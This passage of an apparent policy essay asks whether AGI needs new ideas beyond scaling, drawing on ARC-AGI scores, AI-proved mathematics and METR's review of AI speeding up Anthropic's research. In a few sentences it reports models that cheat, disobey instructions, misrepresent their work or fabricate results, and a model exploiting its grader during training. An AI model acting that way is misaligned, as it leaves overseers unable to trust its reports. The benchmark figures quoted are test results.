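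Sutskever's main complaint was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought models resembled the first. He also suspected that companies chose reinforcement learning tasks that looked like public benchmarks, which would explain why models scored so well on those benchmarks but still brought back an old bug while fixing a new one.

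One reply is that people learn quickly largely because evolution prepared them to. Sutskever accepted this for vision and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He inferred that the brain uses some better general principle of learning, which makes people proof that such learning is possible. He had ideas about the principle but would not discuss them, because researchers in the field no longer share their ideas freely.

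Many readers took him to mean that scaling was over. He then clarified that scaling would keep improving models, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in five to 20 years.

His clarified claim has proved more accurate than the slogan. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster only a few months after the interview, so pretraining still had plenty of room to improve. Larger runs alone can't explain the fall, so research with big computers is a fair description of 2026. But as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, that research improved the existing recipe without replacing it.

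SSI has also come to look more like its rivals. In 2025 Sutskever argued that the $3 billion it had raised was enough, since other companies used most of their compute to serve customers and proving a new idea did not require the largest computers. Patel objected that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. By August 2026 SSI had raised $7 billion and could be about to unveil a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). A month earlier it had gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

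### Other candidates for the missing idea

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks language models are the wrong foundation. He argues that a four-year-old has seen about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, roughly as much data as a large language model reads, and has learned how objects behave, which text describes poorly. He wants to train "world models" on video and other sensory data. These would predict a compressed description of what happens next, leaving out unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf. A machine could then try out actions in its world model before choosing one. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build such systems at his own company, AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

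LeCun also has a mathematical objection to language models. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of error on each token, a 1,000-token answer has only a 37 percent chance of containing no errors. This calculation assumes that the model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models can, which is why their answers grew longer and more accurate at the same time, so this argument now looks weak. The argument about sensory data is stronger.

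Richard Sutton wants machines to learn from the consequences of their own actions. He told Patel in 2025 that a language model has no goal in the world, and therefore no standard for whether what it did was right. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems partly meets his objection, but the model trains on tasks its developers chose and stops learning when they release it. David Silver, who wrote an essay on the "era of experience" with Sutton in 2025, left Google DeepMind in early 2026 for a new company to build machines that learn from their own experience.

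Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is much less sceptical. He expects scaling to be at least a major part of AGI but thinks one or two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer may be needed. At a summit in India in February 2026, he named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as weaknesses in current AI systems. The critic Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, and Francesca Rossi of IBM wants to add explicit, rule-based reasoning.

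Rossi was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when it carried out the survey that sceptics cite most. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76 percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Brodsky's IBM article *Beyond big models* reports this as a belief that deep learning alone isn't enough. That is a stronger claim, since a respondent could expect the missing idea to come from within deep learning, as LeCun does. The AAAI published the survey in March 2025, six months after o1 came out, so it is poor evidence of what researchers think now.

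These researchers agree that something is missing but would fund quite different work. A ministry that believed them would have to back several approaches, as Groves did, with a much vaguer idea than he had of what each had to produce.

### Four missing abilities

Most of the sceptics' complaints come down to four abilities.

Continual learning means improving through experience after training ends. Developers fix a model's weights before they release it, so a lesson from one conversation is lost unless the system saves a note. A model with this ability could start a job badly, improve over six months as a new employee does, and keep its older skills, all without retraining. No leading model is known to do this. Current models rely instead on notes and compressed records of earlier work. SSI's product is meant to overcome this memory limit and adapt to each user in real time, according to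 the Hebrew report *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (גלעד, 2026).

People often confuse two meanings of learning from few examples. A finished model can now learn an unfamiliar game with less practice than a person needs. But developers still can't train a model from scratch on as little data as a child receives, which would be the full version of the ability. Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, an imagined debate between a believer and a sceptic, put a model's training data at the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input. For a government, learning by a finished model probably matters more, because a developer pays for pretraining once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow.

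Generalisation means applying what a model has learned to problems unlike those in its training. The cleanest test would be to leave whole fields out of training and then test the model on them. Outsiders can't do this with frontier models because the companies keep their training data secret. Instead, they use new problems that the companies have not seen. Models have improved enormously on such problems, but a developer can still train on similar ones.

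Reliability means getting an easy task right every time, including when someone rewords it. The best models come close to this on text but do worse on pictures.

### What Chollet built ARC-AGI to measure

Chollet argued in 2019 that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. His first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of small coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and inside versus outside, and each has its own rule, so memorising solutions doesn't help.

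People need about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The winning program in a 2020 contest solved about 20 percent of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations, and performance stayed below 20 percent until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Language models became several thousand times more expensive to train over that period, so this was evidence that larger pretraining runs were not enough.

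ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but combines several rules, and takes people about five minutes per puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, released a year later, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or even the goal. The score for a level is

S = (h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number a good human player needed on a first attempt. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the person scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a model that finished only the first one as efficiently as the human baseline would score 6.7 percent.

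The foundation says humans can solve 100 percent of the games. Ten members of the public with no special training tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished. An ordinary person would therefore not score 100 percent.

### How models passed the tests

The table gives the scores of some leading models. Most come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
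|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

The best model in March scored 0.5 percent, which means it could hardly finish the opening levels. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

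The standard setup lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses the history when it gets long. OpenAI designed these features for general use, and they contain no advice about the games. Memory made more difference than thinking time. Astra scored 96.7 percent on the adapted setup with its reasoning setting at "none", compared with 62.7 percent on the standard setup at maximum effort.

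A team at Duke University studied a few public games and built software tailored to them around Claude Opus 4.6. With this software, the model's score rose from zero to 97.1 percent on one variant of a game but stayed at zero on another, because the strategies the team had built in did not transfer.

Astra used its actions efficiently but was expensive to run. The adapted run cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, whereas the foundation had paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they tried.

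### New ideas or more of the recipe

On ARC-AGI-1, the sceptics were right that something was missing. According to the foundation's paper, even the base models of early 2026 do poorly on the test, and the essential innovation was letting models reason at length before they answer. But the missing ingredient turned out to be reinforcement learning applied to a language model, and once OpenAI had shown that this worked, rivals did the same within months. A sceptic who correctly identified the gap in 2023 could still have badly overestimated how long it would last.

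The later gains on ARC-AGI-2 came partly from practice. A developer can ask a model to invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour for each number, although nobody had mentioned ARC or told it which colour each number stood for. In Chollet's terms, part of the score reflects skill that developers produced by training on more data.

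ARC-AGI-3 was designed to make this harder. Its private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, and the foundation required each new game to differ from existing video games and from the foundation's earlier games. A developer could still have trained on thousands of invented games, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether OpenAI did. Even so, learning to explore any unfamiliar game is a much more general skill than memorising one type of puzzle.

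The timing suggests that no single secret idea was responsible. Claude Opus 5 had already reached 30 percent in July. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 percent six weeks after GPT-6 appeared, too soon for Google to have worked out OpenAI's method and trained a new frontier model from scratch. All three companies were probably improving their base models, reinforcement learning and memory in similar ways.

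That does not make it easy to copy. xAI's Grok 4.7 had the best score from any other developer, at 10 percent, although xAI has had plenty of chips. The comparison is less fair because most of the other developers' entries were small models. But Grok 4.7 was a flagship and scored 61 percent on ARC-AGI-2, so its low score on the games suggests that xAI lacked the methods needed.

Researchers with different ideas have scored lower on the tests. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the 2025 ARC Prize for best paper, has only seven million parameters and improves its answer by passing it through the same small network many times. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports that it solved about 45 percent of ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Since the network is 25,000 times smaller than GPT-3, these results show that a good idea can replace a lot of scale on a narrow task. Nobody has yet shown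 that it can handle anything close to the range of tasks a general model can.

The record as a whole counts against the view that today's approach cannot learn new things from little experience, but it provides much less evidence about transformative AI. ARC Prize calls Astra a major milestone but does not consider it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, which is closer to what a country would need to lead. The foundation has always said it would make new tests as AI systems solved the old ones, but each replacement also makes it harder to refute the claim that an ability is missing.

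### Humanity's First Exam

Google researchers looked for the opposite kind of gap, in things that people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three variants of each. They asked 18 models every version six times. Their strictest score estimates how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four versions four times. If a model gets one version right five times out of six, there is only a one-in-three chance that four of those six answers, drawn at random, are all correct.

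| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all 16 | All 16, mathematics and symbols | All 16, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |

Mistakes in visual perception, such as misjudging positions and directions or miscounting objects, made up 73 percent of wrong answers. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's thinking effort from low to high improved its score from 55 to 97.5 percent on mathematics and symbols, but only from 67 to 70 percent on pictures. People, by contrast, did best on pictures and worse on logic. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail, the sort of poor generalisation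 that Sutskever described.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) supports the finding about vision. Every model in an early round of testing failed the same 62 percent of its counting questions. A weakness in every developer's models could mean that a necessary idea is missing, as LeCun believes, or that nobody has yet collected the right training data.

Humanity's First Exam makes models look worse than they would in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. They also have no equivalent human score. People answered the original questions once, without tools, and were right 90.8 percent of the time, less often than GPT-6.2 Astra. A person who made mistakes at random at that rate would have about a 21 percent chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row. People's mistakes are probably not random, but it is far from clear that an ordinary person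 would beat the best model on the strictest score.

The gap is also closing quickly. OpenAI's score on pictures rose by 16 points between September and November 2026, and Anthropic's doubled in about ten weeks. If reliable vision needed an idea that nobody had, scores would more likely have stayed low, as they did for five years on ARC-AGI-1. Progress may be slower on tasks with hundreds of steps, which one basic mistake can ruin. Kelly and colleagues cite research from early 2026 in which agents' consistency had improved less than their accuracy.

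### Tasks without an answer key

A more serious gap may be in work that nobody can grade automatically. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

Reinforcement learning may explain the gap, because it works best where a computer can check the answer. A computer can't check whether a business strategy was wise or a research question was worth asking, and it may take years to find out. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if the base model knows enough about it and the field provides exact feedback. People can reason about things they know little about and learn from a mentor who never gives them a score.

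Sutskever suggested a better value function as a remedy. This is the part of the system that estimates how well a task is going while it is still under way. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows something went wrong before the game ends. He thought a better value function would make training more efficient, but that developers could get the same results more slowly without it. It would therefore improve the existing recipe, but poor generalisation would remain the open problem.

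Developers also have partial substitutes for an answer key, such as using one model to grade another, but the model in training may learn to exploit the grader, as DeepSeek's did. Better graders may narrow the gap between tasks that have an answer key and tasks that don't, but nobody has a scaling law for good judgement. A government can budget for more verifiable tasks much more easily than for better judgement.

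### Alexander's reply to the sceptics

The blogger Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, and denies that this puts it far away. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. If the last discovery of a certain size came t years ago, the chance that the next one arrives within r years is

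P = r/(t + r)

He works this out for discoveries as big as the transformer and deep learning. The same rule gives the last row:

| Size of the missing idea | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | about 5 years | 16 years |
| Neural networks (1950s) | about 70 | about 23 years | about 70 years |

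Alexander thinks the last row doesn't apply, because the human brain is a neural network and AGI will very likely use one too. He also considers his estimates cautious, since the field has far more researchers than before and AI will increasingly help them. LeCun's position fits the first row and perhaps the second.

The rule is a way of guessing when one knows nothing else, and its result depends on how many discoveries AGI needs. If AGI needed two as big as the transformer, and researchers were looking for both independently, the chance of having both within three years would be about 6 percent. Whether AGI needs one or two therefore makes a large difference to a planner, and even Hassabis won't say which it is.

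The second half of the argument has better evidence. Alexander says that if scaling stopped working, laboratories would try existing proposals, find one that worked and continue from there. Something close to this happened in 2024, when reasoning models arrived just as larger pretraining runs were disappointing their developers. Sutskever is less confident about the supply of proposals, and complained that there were "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". Reasoning models combined known parts, but an idea that needed an unknown part might not be among the existing proposals.

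Alexander expects a new paradigm to spread quickly because the big companies have already built the data centres. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up first. His argument holds if the new method can use the same chips and data. LeCun's world models probably could. A learner of the kind Sutton wants might have to spend months acting in the real world, and more computing power would not shorten that time. The companies that gain most may also change, as they did when OpenAI made better use of the transformer than Google, which invented it.

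Sutskever agrees that rivals would follow. He expects that a successful new product will show other companies that something different is possible, and that they will eventually work out how it works even though the product doesn't reveal it. A state with chips and good engineers but few original researchers could then do what DeepSeek did with reasoning models, though it might have to wait longer.

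Continual learning might make it harder for rivals to follow, though. Patel pointed out that thousands of copies of such a model could work in different jobs and pool what they learned. A rival that reproduced the learning method would still lack that experience. Sutskever expected companies to specialise in different kinds of work, as competitors do in markets and in evolution, because few would want to repeat learning that a rival had already done. Patel replied that the first company to build such a model could have copies learn every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but had a strong intuition that it would not happen.

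## AI systems doing research in mathematics and inside AI companies

Results in mathematics can be checked more reliably than in any other field, because a computer can check a proof line by line. If compute can produce inventions, it should therefore produce them first in mathematics, and in 2026 it did. AI research is slower and more expensive to check, but a company can still measure whether a change made its model better. If compute can produce that kind of research too, a state will have less need for inventive people.

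### Results from 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or could develop a singularity, a point where some quantity becomes infinite within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that a singularity can form. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

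About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars, according to The News International's *OpenAI claims breakthrough on century-old Navier-Stokes maths problem* (2026). That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 100 years of continuous work by one agent. If the total cost was $5 million, each agent-hour cost less than $6.

People contributed to the work, but how much is unclear. OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reported that researchers at New York University and Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had taken advantage of leaked details of research. If they are right, the proof is still correct, but the 88-hour figure leaves out some of the work behind it, and some of the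 ideas came from people.

A month later, an internal Anthropic model refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had long relied on. The first concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The best methods took roughly n² steps for a list of n numbers, and researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. Many arguments that other problems are hard depend on this assumption. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponent to 1.9992. It also refutes the second assumption, by lowering the exponent for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. The model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

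The 3SUM result matters for theory, not for speed. Even for a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2 percent smaller than n².

In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Patel counts hundreds of important results, but concedes that AI has made most of its progress in the parts of mathematics where checking matters most, such as finding counterexamples. Navier–Stokes and 3SUM both fit that description, because one flow that breaks down was enough to settle the first and one faster method was enough to settle the second. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't fit, because a proof has to cover infinitely many cases.

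OpenAI spent more on Navier–Stokes than the prize is worth, but a ministry could fund dozens of such efforts for the cost of developing one leading model. The difficulty is getting access to a model that can do the work. OpenAI and Anthropic both used unreleased models, so in September 2026 no government could have obtained the same proof by renting chips.

### Proving answers and asking questions

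People had posed all of these questions long before, precisely enough that anyone could recognise an answer. Ord objects that posing them so precisely was an essential part of the work. In an essay that Patel quotes, Ord accepts that AI is starting to automate proof but sees "very little evidence" that it can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics.

Many mathematicians share this worry. Sanderson's *If math is more than proof* (2026) describes a common feeling that proofs were always a proxy for the real goal, human understanding. A proof used to be good evidence that somebody had understood something, but a machine's proof is not. Sanderson wants mathematicians to also give academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show why an idea is natural to try.

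Patel replies that because AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without being able to ask powerful questions, the ability to answer well-defined ones must be very valuable. He thinks it is even more valuable in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, and the idea of group theory matters more to them than the answer to most individual conjectures. An AI company wants a training method that produces better models, even if nobody can explain why it works. Deep learning has needed little new theory in 15 years. Testing thousands of possible improvements to training could therefore help an AI company much more than settling thousands of minor conjectures would help mathematics.

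Patel is probably right about improvements to the existing recipe. Most of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue solve problems such as how to do the same arithmetic with less precise numbers, and a patient agent could work through a long list of these. But the comparison with mathematics fails because training methods are harder to check than proofs. Lean can check a finished proof conclusively with little computing power. Testing a training method takes much more, and the result can change with scale. Khatri and colleagues found that methods that led in small runs fell behind in large ones.

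Somebody also has to choose what to measure. Suppose that in early 2024 OpenAI had told 10,000 agents to minimize GPT-4o's pretraining loss. They might have succeeded and still missed reasoning models, because o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but is far more capable. Whether a model could learn to reason at length was the kind of question Ord has in mind, though much smaller than inventing a field of mathematics. Once OpenAI had answered it, the rest of the work suited agents well.

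### METR's study of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also gave them forecasts for a future model, according to a METR statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. It took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

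METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the speedup were close to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The recent trend is about 29 points a year (dprkay 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

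Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the difference. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.4 is probably too low. The benchmarks are also running out of difficult questions, which makes differences between the best models harder to measure.

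Outsiders could not have found the full effect from released models. Mowshowitz reports that the figure was about 1.7 in an Anthropic system card, the document a company publishes with a new model, and rose to 1.9 when recent internal models were added. With public models alone, a sceptic could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, when it introduced its larger Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

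METR guesses that about 80 percent of the current acceleration is due to AI. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, the company would now be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI played a part in late 2025.

This guess is the most important number in the study for a government that hopes to use compute to produce research, and readers can't check it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. Anthropic also removed estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose that it had relied on redacted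 evidence, and quotes Anthropic's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". If that explanation is true, the leading companies have unpublished methods that would be very useful to a country trying to catch up.

METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic withdrew before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

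Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), an unpublished version gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the company had passed that mark. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic's filing for its share sale at the start of November said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that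 it already had. Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

### What the companies count

Companies have published several other figures that seem to show how much research AI does. They measure different things, and none measures how fast the models improve.

| Measure | Change | What it counts |
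|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's approved code written by AI | Low single digits to over 80%, January 2025 to May 2026 | Share of the code, whatever its value |
| Code merged per contributor at Anthropic | Eight times the 2021–24 level by spring 2026 | Amount of code |
| Anthropic's R&D work led by Claude | About 1% to 26%, early 2026 to August | Share of work that needed only high-level human supervision |
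| Anthropic staff's own estimates of their speed-up | About twelvefold by autumn 2026 | Opinion |
| Use of agents by the heaviest 10% of users among OpenAI's researchers | About $1,000 to over $7,000 a day, summer 2026 | Money spent, not results |

The figures for approved code and for work led by Claude come from Chan and colleagues. The rise from 1 to 26 percent is the most striking result in the table because it happened in about half a year and concerns whole pieces of work. But it is a poor measure of speed. If Claude took over 26 percent of the work and the rest took people as long as before, they would finish in 74 percent of the time, a speed-up of 1.35. The real effect could be smaller if Claude mostly led easy jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, or larger if Claude also helped people with the work they still led.

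OpenAI's figure is the closest thing to a price for automated research. At $7,000 a day, a researcher who worked 250 days a year would use $1.75 million worth of agents annually. OpenAI presumably thinks this is worth it, since it could use the same compute to serve customers or train models. But the figure covers only the heaviest users, and it includes unproductive use, such as running 50 agents on a bad idea.

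### How much faster researchers work

The obvious argument against a large speed-up is that researchers do much besides coding. They choose questions, plan experiments, wait for results, argue about what the results mean and write them up. If a researcher spends a share p of the day on coding and AI makes coding s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes up half the working day, making it eight times as fast makes the whole job 1.78 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the job would only be twice as fast.

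Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks this limit is too strict. In a July note (METR 2026), he started from Anthropic's report that each contributor was merging eight times as much code. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, instant coding would free only enough time to produce twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that extra code can partly replace other work. For example, a researcher might run ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

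Kwa's simplest model treats the two kinds of work as equally important:

research output = √(code × other work)

If the amount of code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises to √8, or about 2.83, times its original level. In a version of the calculation where AI speeds up routine code more than important code, output rises to between 2.33 and 2.66 times its original level.

All this assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. Kwa doubts this, and some colleagues at METR doubt it more. In an earlier METR trial, programmers appeared to write around 1.8 times as many lines for the same job when they could use AI, though the margin of error was wide. With that correction, useful code increases about 4.4-fold and the gain in research output falls to about 2.1-fold. If AI instead writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and half the code left after correcting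 for that is almost worthless, the gain is only about 1.6-fold. Kwa also suggests that researchers may write code that contributes nothing to research just because writing it with AI is fun.

Cotra worked backwards from METR's result to estimate how much researchers' work has sped up, and got a much bigger number. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, so if compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and compute for experiments, which Cotra assumes are about equally important. If only the researchers' work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. A company that moves faster also uses up its easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the current speedup is equivalent to everyone at Anthropic working about ten times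 as fast.

This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report, but people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In an early-2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. They had less practice with AI than Anthropic's staff have now, and they used much weaker models.

Kwa's and Cotra's estimates differ widely. Kwa's formula would give a tenfold gain from coding alone only if code output rose a hundredfold. Better models since the spring explain part of the difference. The rest is because either AI now helps a great deal with work other than coding, or it caused less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR believes.

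### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

nostalgebraist makes the best case that AI caused less of it. Nearly all of the acceleration of 2024, when reasoning models appeared, came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's trend didn't move. Anthropic's own trend steepened in late 2025, by about the same factor of two.

OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have sped up once. If coding agents had added a second acceleration on top of the one from reasoning models, at least one of them should now be improving four times as fast as in early 2024. The simplest explanation is that both got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic got it a year later. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either sped up, which would explain why it then caught up.

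METR saw how much compute Anthropic put into pretraining and reinforcement learning separately, which nostalgebraist has not seen, and it still gave AI most of the credit. Its finding about training compute doesn't fully settle the matter, because Anthropic could have moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without making the total grow faster. The evidence that persuaded METR is presumably in the redacted part.

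Anthropic's trend should be steeper but straight if the cause was a late gain from reinforcement learning, and should bend upwards if models are taking over more of the work. So far the points after the break look roughly straight, which supports nostalgebraist's explanation. But there are few points, and if ideas are getting harder to find, a growing contribution from AI could also produce a straight line. Another year of scores would make it much easier to distinguish the two explanations, provided the benchmarks still have enough hard questions.

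dprkay offers a compromise. A single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fits METR's graph quite well. On this view the larger model explains part of what looks like a doubling, and using that model inside the company explains some of the rest.

The dates suggest that AI's role grew during the year. Claude led about 1 percent of Anthropic's research work in early 2026, months after the acceleration began, so AI-led research is very unlikely to have started it. AI that assisted people could have helped, but METR thinks other factors mattered then. By August, Claude was leading a quarter of the work, and METR's guess of 80 percent is much more plausible for the autumn than for the previous winter. OpenAI's loss record suggests a similar sequence, because the most likely cause of its first sharp fall is a backlog of human research.

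### Work the models still can't do

Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" and thought such contributions might come soon. In April, Anthropic had said that the speed-up from AI was mostly in carrying out engineering work rather than in research judgement.

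Even some engineering tasks are too hard for AI systems. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can finish in hours or days. In these tasks, the model has to work out why a real piece of research went wrong. This is more like ordinary laboratory work than solving a Millennium Prize Problem is, because there is no precise statement of what to find. Models also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misrepresent what they have done. Cheating is a bigger problem in AI research than in mathematics. Lean rejects a false proof however persuasive it looks, but a person may have to repeat an expensive experiment to discover that an agent made up the result.

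Some evidence suggests that models are acquiring judgement too. Chan and colleagues report that AI has in some situations predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. One automated system came up with its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Workshops accept much weaker papers than the main conference does, so this shows competence more than originality. The predictions matter more to a government that wants to buy research, because a model that can rank many ideas before anyone tests them saves compute and researchers' time.

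Ranking research ideas is still easier than coming up with one that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates more and more of its AI development to AI, with the endpoint being a system that can design its own successor without people, but says "We are not there yet." For now, a state that bought enough chips to run 10,000 agents would also need a model as good as the ones leading AI companies use internally, and people who knew what to ask it.

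## Estimates of whether computing power can replace researchers

If AI is already speeding up AI research, as METR believes it is at Anthropic, the speedup could compound, because better models would do more of the research that produces better models. The extreme case is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates AI progress by improving AI software, with no growth in hardware. Whether this is possible depends mainly on how well extra research effort can substitute for computing power and how fast good ideas run out. Economists have tried to estimate both, but with very little data.

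### How thinking and experiments combine

Research takes thinking, by people or by AI, and experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas, as opposed to training or running the final model. Economists usually combine the two in this formula:

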